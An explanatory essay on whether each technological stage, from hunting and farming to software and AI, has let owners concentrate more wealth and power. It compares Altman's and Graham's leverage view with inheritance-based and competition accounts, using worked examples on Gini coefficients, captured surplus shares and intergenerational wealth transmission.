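# Automation and the concentration of wealth and power, from hunting and farming to AI

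## What the historical argument claims and how concentration is measured

Automation replaces human work with tools and machines. Water mills replaced people who ground grain by hand, the printing press replaced scribes, and the spinning jenny replaced hand spinners. Economists and historians have long argued about who ends up with the gains. AI has reopened the argument because it could take over many kinds of work at once. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, contrasts AI with those older machines on this point.

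According to a common argument, each major technology in human history let a single successful person or firm gain more than the technology before it had allowed, and AI will continue the trend, perhaps by a very long way. Sam Altman, who now runs the AI company OpenAI, and the investor Paul Graham have both written essays along these lines. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, makes the argument in terms of assets. Land mattered most in ancient times, machines and factories mattered most in the modern era, and data will matter most in this century.

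### The argument in five steps

The argument has no standard text, and versions differ in which stages they include. A full version covers five stages. The question at each stage is what stopped the operator, the person or firm that runs a productive activity, from gaining more.

1. The hunter. A good spear brings in more meat than a bad one, but meat spoils, and a band that walks from camp to camp owns only what it can carry. However skilled the hunter, the gain stops at about what the camp can eat before the meat goes off.
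2. The landholder. Grain keeps and a field stays where it is, so a family can pile up wealth and leave it to its children. Now land runs short. An estate's harvest can't grow for long without more acres, and the neighbours already hold those.
3. The factory owner. A mill standing on one acre can clothe a region, so land matters much less. The owner needs workers, though, and workers need supervision: foremen, then managers to watch the foremen. Past some size the firm costs more to supervise than it earns by growing.
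4. The software company. A program is expensive to write and costs almost nothing to copy. While programs travelled on disks in cardboard boxes, copying and distribution still capped sales. Over the internet a company can sell to every connected person on the day it finishes the product, and its main remaining constraint is the staff who write, sell and maintain it.
5. The AI owner. The limit left over is the need for human labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run, in 80,000 Hours' figures. Somebody has to pay all those people, and also convince them that the work is at least acceptable. An owner whose AI systems could do the work would have to do neither.

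The steps up to the software company largely describe growing reach, meaning the number of people one operator can serve. Reach grew from a camp to an estate's dependants, then to a region, then to everyone with an internet connection. The largest software companies already serve a good part of humanity, so reach has little room left to grow. The AI step therefore rests on a different mechanism, doing without workers. It is also a forecast, while the other four steps are history. Labour is the "last" limit only because the list ends there, since an AI owner still needs chips and electricity and still has to deal with rivals and a government.

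### Three claims inside the argument

People who make the historical argument tend to shift between three answers about what rises from one step to the next: the amount the best operator earns, the fraction of the value that the operator keeps, and the operator's power over other people.

Suppose a medicine costs $10 a dose to make and is worth $100 to each patient who takes it. The surplus, the value an activity produces beyond what it costs, is $90 a dose. If the company charges $30, it keeps $20 and the patient comes out $70 ahead. The captured share is the fraction of the surplus that the operator or owner keeps, here 20/90, or about 22%. (Real surpluses get cut more ways than this. Workers may get some of it in their wages, and the state takes some in tax.)

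If the company drops its price to $15 and reaches a thousand times as many patients, its profit rises 250-fold, while its captured share falls below 6%. If instead the disease becomes ten times rarer and the price goes up to $90, the captured share rises to 89%, but profit falls 60% from its original level. A record fortune alone is therefore not evidence that owners are keeping a larger share of what their businesses create. Owners can also end up poorer while taking a larger share, if the surplus shrinks enough.

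The company's portion goes to its owners. An owner is whoever holds the legal claim to an asset and its income, and may not be the one who operates it. For example, Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic but owns only a small stake in it, according to The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* (2026).

Wealth and power do not always go together. The medicine company may be very rich, but it has hardly any power over its patients if a rival sells an equally good drug. If it is the only supplier, it has power over them even at $15 a dose. The economist Branko Milanovic, in ProMarket's *What is the meaning of wealth?*, gives the example of Stalin, who could direct far more labour than any billionaire could hire. Stalin had the use of about twenty residences but could leave none of that "wealth" to his children.

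Versions of the historical argument rely on different claims. Altman's essay is mainly about how much people create and own, and Harari's is about who will control whom. A reader could accept either claim and reject the other without contradiction.

### How economists measure concentration

No standard statistic records the captured share, because no one's accounts include the $70 that each patient gained. Economists mostly measure how income or wealth is spread across people, and that can move in the opposite direction from the captured share. When the medicine company cuts its price and its market grows a thousandfold, its owner's net worth rises sharply, but the patients' much larger gain goes unrecorded. Wealth looks more concentrated even though the captured share has fallen.

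The most widely used measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one holder has everything. For $N$ households with holdings $y_i$ and average holding $\mu$,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |y_i - y_j|}{2N^2\mu}$$

For example, if five households have wealth of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the gaps between the ten pairs add up to 40. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 80. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 4 = 200, which gives a Gini of 0.40. If one household had all 20 units, the Gini would be 0.80. The Gini can get close to 1 only in a large population.

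A top share is simpler. It is the fraction of the total that the richest group holds. The richest of the five households has 10 of the 20 units, so the share of the top 20% is 50%. Subramanian (2025), in *Some Considerations Relating to the Measurement and Mitigation of Inequality*, notes that the Gini draws on the whole distribution, but very different societies can have the same Gini. Five households with 0, 1, 5, 7 and 7 units also have a Gini of 0.40, and their top share is only 35%. The difference in top shares can be much larger in larger populations. *On the Limitations of Some Current Usages of the Gini Index* gives an example with one rich and one poor class in which the income share of the top 1% varies more than sixteenfold while the Gini stays the same. A top share, however, ignores how the rest is divided, so it would be the same whether the other households were all comfortable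 or half of them were destitute.

For an argument about the very largest fortunes, the Gini is close to useless. Alvaredo (2010), in *Note on the Relationship between Top Income Shares and the Gini Coefficient*, proves a handy approximation. If a tiny group holds a share $S$ of the total, and the Gini among everyone else is $G^*$, then

$$G \approx G^*(1-S) + S$$

If $G^*$ is 0.70 and one person owns 1% of a country's wealth, the Gini is 0.703. If that person's share doubles to 2%, a very large amount for one individual, the Gini rises only to 0.706. Most statisticians would attribute a change that small to noise.

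The incomes of the top 1% as a whole can noticeably change the Gini, but household surveys often miss them. Alvaredo gives the example of Argentina, where the income Gini calculated from a survey barely changed, from 0.511 in 2001 to 0.509 in 2003. When he added the top 1% from tax records, it rose from 0.574 to 0.592.

A farming society's Gini is also hard to compare with an industrial society's because the maximum possible inequality differs between them. Our World in Data's *How unequal were pre-industrial societies?* (2025) explains that this maximum rises with average income. Where the average income is barely above subsistence, a ruling class can't take much without starving the people it takes from. In Alvaredo's formula, if everyone outside a tiny elite lives at bare subsistence, $G^*$ is zero and the Gini equals the elite's share of income. If the average income is 1.25 times subsistence,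 the elite can take at most a fifth of all income, so the Gini can't go above 0.20. At four times subsistence, the maximum is 0.75.

Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, call this ceiling the inequality possibility frontier. They divide actual inequality by it to get the inequality extraction ratio. A Gini of 0.20 gives a ratio of 100% in the poorer of those two societies and about 27% in the richer one. This ratio is probably the closest published measure of a captured share for a whole society, though it treats everything above subsistence as the surplus and doesn't show which activity produced it. It also can't substitute for a top share. Milanovic (2024), in *How Rich Were the Rich?*, used 53 social tables, which list a society's classes with their numbers and incomes, and found that the share of the top 1% does not always move with either the Gini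 or the extraction ratio.

To compare individual fortunes across periods, writers often use the fortune-to-GDP ratio, which is one person's wealth divided by a year's national output. Somebody with $15 billion in a country that produces $1 trillion a year has a ratio of 1.5%, about what The Economist gives for the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller at his peak. A fortune is a stock built up over decades and GDP is a flow over one year, so the ratio is not a share of the economy. It also leaves out most of what people mean by power. The Economist ranked American tycoons by their personal wealth, their firms' revenue, employment and market value, and how tightly they controlled those firms. Henry Ford came first, ahead of the richer Rockefeller. The ratio hardly works at all for rulers. MeasuringWorth, a website for comparing sums of money across time, declines to compare Genghis Khan with Rockefeller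 because an absolute ruler did not need money to command resources.

Most of the largest fortunes today consist of shares, and their published value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares held. The owner could not sell them all at that price. McCormick (2026), in *Elon Musk's trillion dollars aren't real*, argues that Musk, the first person with a fortune above $1 trillion, would collapse the value of his shares by selling them. Paper values also change quickly. Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, puts Musk's fortune at $1.32 trillion in mid-June 2026, $683.6 billion at the start of August and $1.04 trillion in early October. RIA Novosti (2026), citing *Forbes*, reported that it was below $1 trillion again a week later. The ratio of his fortune to GDP nearly halved in about seven weeks that summer, so any comparison with Rockefeller depends heavily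 on the date chosen.

Milanovic prefers to measure a fortune by the amount of labour it can command, an idea he takes from Adam Smith. The Globalist's *Who was the richest person ever?* calculates that the Roman magnate Crassus could command the labour incomes of 32,000 people and Rockefeller those of 116,000, which makes Rockefeller more than three times as rich. The gap is much smaller relative to population, because Crassus's 32,000 were one in every 1,500 people in the Roman Empire and Rockefeller's 116,000 were one in every 1,100 Americans. The measure worked best when ordinary wages were much the same everywhere. For Bill Gates, Milanovic says in the ProMarket piece, it is unclear whether to use American wages or a notional world wage.

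The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. If a country produces $100 billion in a year and pays out $60 billion in wages and $40 billion in profits, rent and interest, its capital share is 40%. If machines replace some of the workers and total wages fall to $50 billion with output unchanged, the capital share rises to 50%. It would be 50% whether one family owned every machine or each citizen held an equal stake through a pension fund, so a rising capital share means concentration only if ownership is already narrow. Self-employment also makes the capital share harder to measure. A self-employed farmer's income, for example, is partly a wage and partly a return on land, and statisticians have to split it by convention.

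### Four views and where they part

Altman and Graham hold the leverage view that technology multiplies what the most able or luckiest operator can earn, and that the largest fortunes therefore grow as technology advances.

According to the inheritance and institutions view, lasting economic inequality comes from assets that families can hand down and from the political power that protects those assets. Bowles and Fochesato (2024) give this explanation for early farming societies in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*. In *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues test it on archaeological remains.

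80,000 Hours argues that AI removes the old limits on concentration, because a small group that no longer needs human workers could gather more wealth and political power than any earlier technology allowed.

According to the competition view, buyers gain many times what the owner captures. An article from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, applies this view to Musk's companies.

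These views are less opposed than they look, since the leverage view is mostly about absolute gain and the competition view about captured share, and both could be right about the same company. They do give different answers to four questions:

- Did concentration rise at each stage of history, and was the technology the cause? The leverage view needs a yes to both. On the inheritance view a new tool makes little lasting difference until somebody can own, defend and bequeath what it produces.
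- Who keeps the value that AI creates? If rival companies can copy one another's systems, prices fall and buyers get most of it. If one company stays far ahead, it can charge almost what its systems are worth.
- Does human work keep a share of income once machines can do most of it? Past machines left plenty for people to do, and the dispute is over whether AI will too.
- Does owning AI turn into control over people and governments? 80,000 Hours treats this as a further step that existing laws and institutions might block. Samuel Bowles, in the Santa Fe Institute's *How a 5,000-year-old technology, politics, and culture led to modern wealth inequality*, puts politics earlier in the chain: whether AI widens inequality in the first place depends on whether economic elites can further concentrate their political power and their ownership of the technology.

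## The view that technology multiplies what the best operator earns

Holders of the leverage view think small differences in ability matter more as tools improve. In his 2014 essay, Altman wrote that differences in ability and work ethic had a linear effect on wealth a long time ago and have an exponential one now. He thinks the disparity has "probably been growing since the beginning of technology". Technology also often replaces workers with machines, and it lets a company sell a great product worldwide at once instead of in one area. But all the figures in the essay come from the modern United States, so the claim about earlier ages is a guess.

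In *Mind the Gap*, Graham (2004) reckons that a tractor let an energetic farmer plough six times as much land in a day as he could with horses, provided he learned to farm in a new way. Of two neighbours who did equally well with horses, one could end up ploughing six times as much as the other if only one of them made the change. Because technology improves exponentially, Graham expects differences in productivity to keep widening. Graham (2016) argues that toolmaking was already speeding up in the Mesolithic, the middle part of the Stone Age, but too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

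In *How People Get Rich Now*, Graham (2021) says that IBM reached a billion dollars in yearly revenue (at 2020 prices) 45 years after its founding. Hewlett-Packard took 25 years and Microsoft 13, and fast-growing companies now take seven or eight. Founders also keep more of the stock, because they need investors less than they did when starting a company meant building a factory. IBM and Microsoft are hand-picked successes, but the argument is about the most successful companies. In an August 2026 post, Graham (2026) called it a "pervasive myth" that tax policy explains growing inequality, and attributed the growth to technology.

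### What "exponential" means here

Altman doesn't define the word. Graham (2023) is more careful, and describes two ways in which rewards can grow faster than performance.

Compounding is one way a small difference in performance can become a large difference in reward. If performance $p$ sets a growth rate, the reward after time $t$ is proportional to $p^t$. A company that grows 5% a week grows about 13-fold in a year, and one that grows 7% a week grows about 34-fold. After two years the faster company is seven times as large as the slower one. *Graham Contra AOC* (Van Horn, 2026) summarises how Graham applies this to billionaires, arguing that founders help their customers so much that word of mouth makes the business grow exponentially.

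The other is a threshold, where even a tiny lead wins everything, as when a runner wins a race by a hundredth of a second. The two often go together, because in a market with network effects, where each new user makes the product more useful to the rest, a company that grows fast enough can shut out its competitors.

Compounding stops when there is no room left to grow. Graham points out that herding should have made people exponentially rich, since more animals have more offspring, but the grazing land ran out. A startup runs out of new customers in the same way. The final size of a founder's fortune therefore depends heavily on how big the company gets before its growth levels off, which depends mostly on how many customers it can reach.

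### Barristers, singers and superstars

Economists noticed this pattern long before software. In *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890 and in its eighth edition by 1920, Alfred Marshall observed that a businessman of average ability and luck was earning a lower rate of profit than ever before, while one with exceptional genius and good luck could amass a huge fortune faster than anyone had in the past. He saw the same split in paintings, with first-rate ones selling at higher prices than ever and moderately good ones at lower prices than ever.

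Marshall gave two causes, the general growth of wealth and new means of communication. Barristers gained almost entirely from growing wealth, because a rich client whose fortune or reputation is at stake will consider hardly any fee too high. Business leaders gained from both, since railways and telegraphs let a man who already held a commanding position run much larger businesses over a wider area. The singer Mrs Billington reportedly earned £10,000 in a season at the start of the nineteenth century. Marshall doubted that any singer would exceed that by nearly as much as business leaders had exceeded their predecessors' earnings, as long as a human voice could reach only a limited number of people.

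In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen asked why top performers earn so much more than the second rank when most listeners can barely tell them apart. His answer has two parts. Lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, so several mediocre concerts don't add up to one great one. And some technologies let a few sellers serve an entire market at little extra cost. Where both conditions hold, a tiny difference in quality becomes an enormous difference in income. Clement (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, illustrates this with the tenor Enrico Caruso. Before the phonograph, the best singer most people ever heard was probably a local one, but afterwards Caruso's recordings could reach listeners around the world. A plumber meets only the first condition, because even the best one in town can fix only so many sinks in a day.

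Michele Boldrin and David Levine, whose model Clement also describes, show that superstar incomes can arise under perfect competition as well as monopoly. In their model, cheaper copying at first raises all performers' pay at the same rate. As copying gets even cheaper, it drives out the least efficient performers, until the best one has the whole market.

The superstar may not be the most talented. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, writes that economists have no agreed account of how talent relates to success. This is a problem for Altman and Graham, who mostly treat large rewards as the result of technology magnifying ability, because technology would magnify the effects of luck just as well. Graham concedes in the 2023 essay that luck matters more when people work on their own instead of inside organisations, and he thinks technology increasingly allows them to do so.

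### A pricing example

In a simple example, two producers sell rival versions of the same product, one with a quality of 1.1 and the other 1.0. Production costs nothing. Buyers value each unit of quality at $10, so the better version is worth $11 to each buyer and the other is worth $10.

The rival would rather cut its price than lose a sale, and with no costs it can cut all the way to zero. A buyer can then get $10 of value for free. The best producer can charge at most $1 more than the rival, because at $1.01 the buyer is better off with the free version. At just under $1, everyone buys the better version.

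The best producer makes $30 serving a village of 30 buyers and $3 billion serving 3 billion buyers. In both cases the surplus is $11 per buyer and the producer keeps $1 of it, so the captured share is 1/11, or about 9%.

For $n$ buyers who value a unit of quality at $v$, and qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$,

$$\text{profit} = n\,v\,(q_1 - q_2) \qquad\qquad \text{captured share} = \frac{q_1 - q_2}{q_1}$$

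Marshall's two causes both enter the profit formula, where better communications raise $n$ and general wealth raises $v$, but neither changes the captured share. In this example, technology multiplies the best producer's fortune a hundred million times, and buyers still get $10 out of every $11. Marshall thought something like this was true of the railway magnate who founded the Vanderbilt family. He guessed that the man probably saved the American public more than he accumulated.

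Now suppose the best plumber can serve only 30 customers and his rivals have room for everyone else. He makes $30, no matter how many people want to hire him. He can earn more only by finding customers who care more about quality. Thirty clients who value a unit of quality at $10,000 would each pay him $1,000 extra. Marshall's barristers were in roughly this position.

Distance can also limit a producer's reach, and the arithmetic is then very different. Imagine 100 towns of 30 people, each with one producer and no trade between them. One town has the producer of quality 1.1, and the other 99 have producers of quality 1.0. Because none of them has competition, each can charge whatever the product is worth. Then someone invents a way to sell in every town at once.

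| | Isolated towns | One market |
|---|---|---|
| Best producer's income | $330 | $3,000 |
| Income of the other 99 together | $29,700 | $0 |
| Best producer's part of all producers' income | 1.1% | 100% |
| What buyers keep | $0 | $30,000 |
| Share of the surplus that producers keep | 100% | 9% |

The best producer gets nine times richer and the other 99 are ruined, so income inequality among producers rises greatly. But the captured share collapses, because the technology that let the best producer into every town also ended 100 local monopolies. Real towns usually have more than one producer, so the actual fall would be smaller.

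The fortune is also fragile. If the rival improves to 1.09, the price premium drops to ten cents, profit on 3 billion buyers drops to $300 million, and the captured share falls below 1%. If the rival draws level, the profit is gone and buyers keep the full $11. Marshall describes this happening to England, which once had something close to a monopoly of the new manufacturing methods. Then America and Germany caught up, and England's special products lost nearly all their monopoly value. The same thing happened to copying clerks, who had earned more than almost any manual worker when few people could write. Graham's farmer does very well while he is the only one with a tractor, but once all his neighbours have learned to use one, much of the gain goes to people who buy food.

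The rival in the example earns nothing, but a real rival has rent to pay and probably spent a lot on developing its version, so it may leave the market. The best producer could then charge almost $11, make $33 billion instead of $3 billion, and keep nearly the entire surplus. Reach can therefore raise the captured share indirectly, by driving out rivals. The figure of 1/11 holds only while a rival stays in business or could quickly come back.

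### Whether a wider gap is a sign of health

Graham argues that technology widens the income gap, and in the 2004 essay he proposes that in a modern society a widening gap is "a sign of health". If technology makes people's productivity more and more unequal and their incomes don't follow, he sees three possible explanations: innovation has stopped, the people who could create the most wealth aren't doing it, or they are doing it without getting paid. He thinks the first two are plainly bad and the third can't last, because people will write an operating system for fun but won't answer support calls unless they are paid.

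The pricing example makes the third possibility look less alarming. If both producers improve to a quality of 10, the surplus per buyer rises ninefold, to $100, and neither producer makes any profit. In Graham's terms, they are creating wealth without being able to charge for it, but only because they have matched each other. No tax collector or warlord has taken anything. Graham could reply that nobody would have bothered to improve if they had expected this. He would have a point, since a producer needs to get ahead for a while, or at least hope to, but that doesn't establish how large the reward must be.

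In *The Entrepreneurship/Inequality Myth* (Digitopoly, 2016), the economist Joshua Gans agrees that entrepreneurs need to get more in absolute terms but denies that they need a larger fraction of the total, which is what he takes Graham to be defending. He predicts that inequality in Silicon Valley should fall during its most successful periods, though he says he doesn't know whether anybody has checked. That prediction seems doubtful if inequality is measured in money, because wealth becomes more unequal when 3 billion people each pay $1 to one person. His case is better if one counts the benefit that buyers get from the product, as he mainly does.

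Graham's own account of the twentieth century also conflicts with a steady upward trend. He counts 60 heirs among the 100 richest Americans in 1982 and only 27 in 2020. But only about 20% of the 4,047 American millionaires on a newspaper's 1892 list had inherited their money. He attributes the mid-century shortage of self-made fortunes to financiers such as J. P. Morgan, who merged thousands of firms into a few hundred giants and so made it very hard to get rich by starting a company until the 1970s. The economist John Cochrane (2021) builds on this in *More inequality* to suggest that the mid-century had too little inequality, rather than that the present has too much.

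That may be true, but technology kept advancing between 1900 and 1970, and by Graham's account the new fortunes mostly went to people in oil and property. For two generations, the way industry was organised overrode technology's tendency to multiply what the best operators earned.

### Fortunes before industry

Graham concedes even more about earlier periods, writing in 2004 that for most of human history people usually got rich by stealing. Herders raided one another's cattle. In farming societies, the winners of a war took the losers' estates, and in peacetime rulers taxed whatever they could. William the Conqueror gave the lands of the Anglo-Saxon nobles to his followers in the 1060s, and Henry VIII did the same with the estates of the monasteries in the 1530s. In seventeenth-century England, the great fortunes still came more from government office, and from what people would now call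 corruption, than from commerce. Graham argues that creating wealth did not become a faster way to get rich than stealing it until the Industrial Revolution.

This view explains hunting and farming poorly. William the Conqueror's followers were not the best farmers in England, but if a better plough had raised the harvest on their new estates, they would have collected the extra grain without knowing how to plough. A serf who ploughed well had little reason to produce more, since, as Graham notes, there wasn't much point in making more than he could hide. Hunters don't support the view either, because according to the historical argument they couldn't accumulate anything.

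Technology may still have mattered because it produced things worth stealing. A conqueror gains far more from granaries and fields than from a camp of hunters. But then the large gains go to whoever is best at taking. Graham explains in his 2023 essay that conquest compounds, because more territory supports a stronger army, which can take more territory. He says people who got rich before industry usually did it "like emperors". A defender of the leverage view could count conquest as another skill with accelerating returns. The defender could then still claim that the returns to the best operator are very old, but would have to give up the idea that large fortunes are a sign of health.

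The exponential curve that starts with stone tools may be real, but it tracks what people can make, and for nearly all of its length it doesn't explain who was rich. The leverage view's evidence about fortunes comes from the factory and software stages, which cover about two and a half centuries rather than ten thousand years. Whether measured incomes in those stages fit Rosen's model is a separate question.

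People continued to get rich by taking from others after 1800. Graham allows in *Mind the Gap* that bribery, robbery and monopoly account for "some of the biggest individual fortunes", though he denies that they are the root cause of unequal incomes in general. That is a reasonable defence for incomes in general, but the exceptions may matter most in an argument about the very largest fortunes. Marshall similarly traced some of the American magnates' gains to business combinations that exploited a whole trade or district, partly behind a protective tariff. In a reply to Graham that appears in Boing Boing's *Tim O'Reilly schools Paul Graham on inequality* (2016), the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that inflated share prices and executive pay let many people reap rewards they never earned.

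### Cars, watches and schools

Graham also argued, in 2004, that income is only one of several gaps between rich and poor, and that technology has narrowed most of the others. A century earlier, the rich had carriages and houses full of servants while other people walked or took the omnibus. By 2004, he wrote, even the poorest Americans drove cars, and the main difference with an expensive handmade car was that it broke down more often. His best example is the watch. An ordinary Timex gains or loses about half a second a day. The most accurate mechanical watch he could find, a Patek Philippe priced at about $220,000, could be off by as much as two seconds a day and needed winding.

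This fits the pricing example well. Where copies cost little to make, a company profits most by selling the same good product to everybody, and a billionaire can't buy a much better one. Statistics on income and wealth leave out what ordinary buyers gain from this.

Some things, however, such as a place at a famous university, are not cheap to copy. Graham reports in his footnotes that about 1.7% of American children attended private non-religious schools, but 36% of Princeton's class of 2007 came from them, which he calls a "huge loophole". His claim that the rich live like everyone else also rests largely on the rich people he knows, who work in technology companies and presumably have friends with good salaries.

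Two people who wear the same Timex can also have very unequal power, for example if one owns the company that employs the other. On power, Graham says only that getting rich no longer requires buying politicians, as it did for railway and oil magnates, and that the great fortunes he saw in Silicon Valley in 2016 didn't seem to be destroying democracy.

### Altman on intervention and AI

Altman accepts the same mechanism but is far more worried about it. He wrote in 2014 that without intervention, technology would probably lead to an "untenable disparity", and that countries where wealth becomes too unequal tend to end badly even if most people are getting richer. He raised the idea of a basic income of $15,000 a year for every American adult, which he estimated would cost about $3.5 trillion, or a little over 20% of GDP at the time. He doubted that it would do much to reduce the feeling of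 unfairness.

His remedies have changed since, but he still wants both large fortunes and a wide distribution of the gains. In a July 2025 post, he said that governments usually do a worse job than markets but that everyone has to be in the "up elevator", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI chief declares love for US while lamenting Democratic Party's radical turn*. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), by May 2026 he favoured "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed cash payment. OpenAI had by then proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on AI-driven returns in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describing the ideas as exploratory and a starting point for discussion.

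The 2014 essay makes one large exception to its argument. "If really great AI comes along, all bets are off," Altman wrote. The leverage view assumes that a person operates the technology, and it concerns how much more the best operator can do with it than the next best. If both rent the same AI system and it does most of the work, the difference between them might shrink to almost nothing. It might also grow, if people differ more in directing AI than they did in the work it replaced. Early evidence on which workers gain from AI is relevant to this question. In either case, the company that makes the AI system is now also a producer, and its profit depends on how far its system is ahead of the next best one.

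## The view that inheritance and institutions decide who gets rich

On the inheritance and institutions view, large and lasting inequality requires an asset that a family can defend and hand down, and rules that let some people hold that asset while keeping others out. Skill and good tools can put a farmer ahead of his neighbours for a lifetime, but most of his skill dies with him. The grandson of one of William the Conqueror's barons could be idle, foolish or ill for most of his life and still live well off the estates his grandfather had won. He is the normal case on this view, whereas the leverage view explains little about his wealth because he doesn't operate anything.

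### How luck piles up across generations

Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, put the idea into one short equation. Let $x$ be a household's wealth, measured as its distance from the average. Then

$$x_{\text{child}} = b\,x_{\text{parent}} + \text{shock}$$

The transmission coefficient $b$ is the part of the parents' advantage or disadvantage that reaches the children. If $b$ is 0, every child starts from the average. If $b$ is close to 1, children start almost where their parents finished. The shock is luck, such as a cattle plague or a run of good harvests, and has nothing to do with the parents' wealth. (The model uses logarithms, so the distance is a multiple of typical wealth. With a $b$ of 0.5, the children of a family with four times the typical wealth can expect about twice.)

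Each generation's luck adds the same variance, $s^2$, and the variance left over from the generation before shrinks by a factor of $b^2$:

$$V_{\text{new}} = b^2\,V_{\text{old}} + s^2$$

Suppose a society starts out perfectly equal, with a shock variance of 1 and a $b$ of 0.6. The variance is 1 after one generation, 1.36 after two and 1.49 after three. It stops growing when the old inequality that fades in each generation equals the new inequality that luck adds. That happens at

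$$V = \frac{s^2}{1-b^2}$$

which is 1.56 in this case.

| $b$ | Long-run variance, as a multiple of shock variance | Expected wealth of the children of a family with 16 times typical wealth | Expected wealth of the grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.7 times typical | 1.1 times typical |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 5.3 times typical | 2.7 times typical |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 12.1 times typical | 9.4 times typical |

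The multiplier rises very little while $b$ is low, then steeply as $b$ approaches 1. When $b$ is 1 or more, inequality keeps growing and never settles at a steady level. Bowles and Fochesato describe how this can happen over part of the range of wealth, when people who already have a lot earn higher returns or can turn their wealth into political power. On the Indonesian island of Sumba, owners of large buffalo herds can borrow more animals on good terms, slaughter them at feasts that raise their political standing, and use that standing to gain more wealth.

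The equation has no term for talent, so inequality would build up even if everyone were equally able. Dynasties can also rise and fall while the gap between top and bottom persists. Defenders of the view can therefore answer Graham's point that most of the richest Americans are no longer heirs, because a founder's fortune can count as one very large shock. But the model doesn't explain why a lucky break can now be worth a hundred billion dollars when in a herding society it was worth a few extra cows.

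### Hunters, gardeners, herders and farmers

To estimate $b$, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues collected data on parents and their grown children in 21 populations. Five were hunter-gatherers, four were horticulturalists (who mostly garden without ploughs and have land to spare), four were herders and eight were farmers. They ranged from the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, to English families between 1540 and 1845.

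The researchers measured three kinds of wealth. Embodied wealth is a person's strength, skill and number of surviving children. Relational wealth is allies and food-sharing partners. Material wealth is land, livestock, houses and tools. For each of 43 measures, the researchers calculated how closely children resembled their parents after adjusting for age. Anthropologists who knew the populations judged how much each kind of wealth mattered to a household's well-being, and the researchers used those judgements as weights.

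| | Weight of material wealth | $b$ for material wealth | $b$ for all wealth | Gini for all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Horticulturalists | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Herders | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Farmers | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The horticulturalists grow crops but have a low $b$, as hunters do, so growing food can't be what makes a society unequal. Even with a $b$ this low, opportunity is not equal. A child born into the richest tenth of a hunting or horticultural population was over three times as likely to end up in the richest tenth as a child born into the poorest tenth. The ratio was about 11 among farmers and above 20 among herders.

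These numbers are rough. The sample is not random, because it includes every population the team knew of that had suitable data and whose researchers would share it. The figure for the camels of the Juhaina Arabs in Chad comes from only 21 parent-child pairs. Errors in measuring the parents' wealth also lower $b$, and the team estimates that correcting for them might raise the figures for material wealth by 20 to 40 percent. Two generations may also be too few. According to *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects*, some scholars who traced families over five generations put the correlation at 0.70 to 0.75, higher than in most comparisons of parents and children.

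The paper also describes the herders and farmers as more unequal than the modern United States, but it compares their Gini for wealth with the American Gini for income. Bowles and Fochesato put the average wealth Gini of societies with states at about 0.70 over the past 2,300 years, excluding those that relied heavily on slaves. Compared with that average, small-scale farmers look fairly equal.

A bigger problem is that the equation explains only a small part of the gap in inequality between the groups. The overall $b$ rises from about 0.19 in the two more equal groups to about 0.40 in the two less equal ones, which increases the long-run variance by only 14%. The Gini rises from about 0.26 to 0.45, which requires roughly three times the variance if the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve. Using $b$ for material wealth alone, which rises from 0.13 to 0.61, brings the increase in variance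 to 57%. The rest would have to come from larger shocks, which the study could not measure.

Larger shocks are plausible, because a family can lose a whole herd in a week, while a living person's strength or skill doesn't change that much. So the view holds up, but "inheritance" is too narrow a name for it, because owning something that can multiply or vanish seems to matter at least as much as passing it on.

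### Why land raises $b$ and labour does not

Suppose a household with hoes can tend two hectares, and each hectare yields a tonne of grain. A son who inherits ten hectares still harvests two tonnes, the same as a neighbour with two hectares. He could try to hire people, but where land is plentiful they can farm for themselves and will want nearly the whole crop. His inheritance is almost worthless, and his harvest depends on how hard he can work. If he has oxen that let him plough all ten hectares, he harvests ten tonnes, while the neighbour, who has only two hectares to plough, still harvests two.

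In *The Farming-Inequality Nexus*, Bogaard, Fochesato and Bowles call the hoe economy labour-limited and the plough economy land-limited. Farming is labour-limited when a bit more labour would add a lot to the harvest compared with a bit more land. Manure strengthens this effect, because extra weeding and tending add more to the harvest on manured land. An ox team could prepare as much land as 2 to 15 people with hoes, so the plough made labour relatively plentiful and land relatively scarce.

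Part of the rise in the overall $b$ comes from the weights. Land passes to children far more reliably than strength or skill does, and in a land-limited economy it accounts for much more of a family's living. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues attribute 45% of the gap in $b$ between the more equal and the less equal groups to the weights and the other 55% to institutions, mainly because herders and farmers pass on a larger part of whatever material wealth they have. Bogaard and colleagues add that prosperous households with animals to fall back on may stop sharing food with their neighbours, a practice that used to soften everyone's bad luck. A team of oxen costs the same whether it ploughs two hectares or ten, so the families with the most land were the first to find it worth buying. When Bogaard and colleagues later applied the distinction to archaeological sites worldwide, the land-limited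 ones were more unequal on average.

Where the law allows slavery, owners can buy, accumulate and bequeath other people's labour as they would land. A crop that needs a lot of work, such as cotton, can then produce the same inequality as scarce land, even if the plants and tools stay the same.

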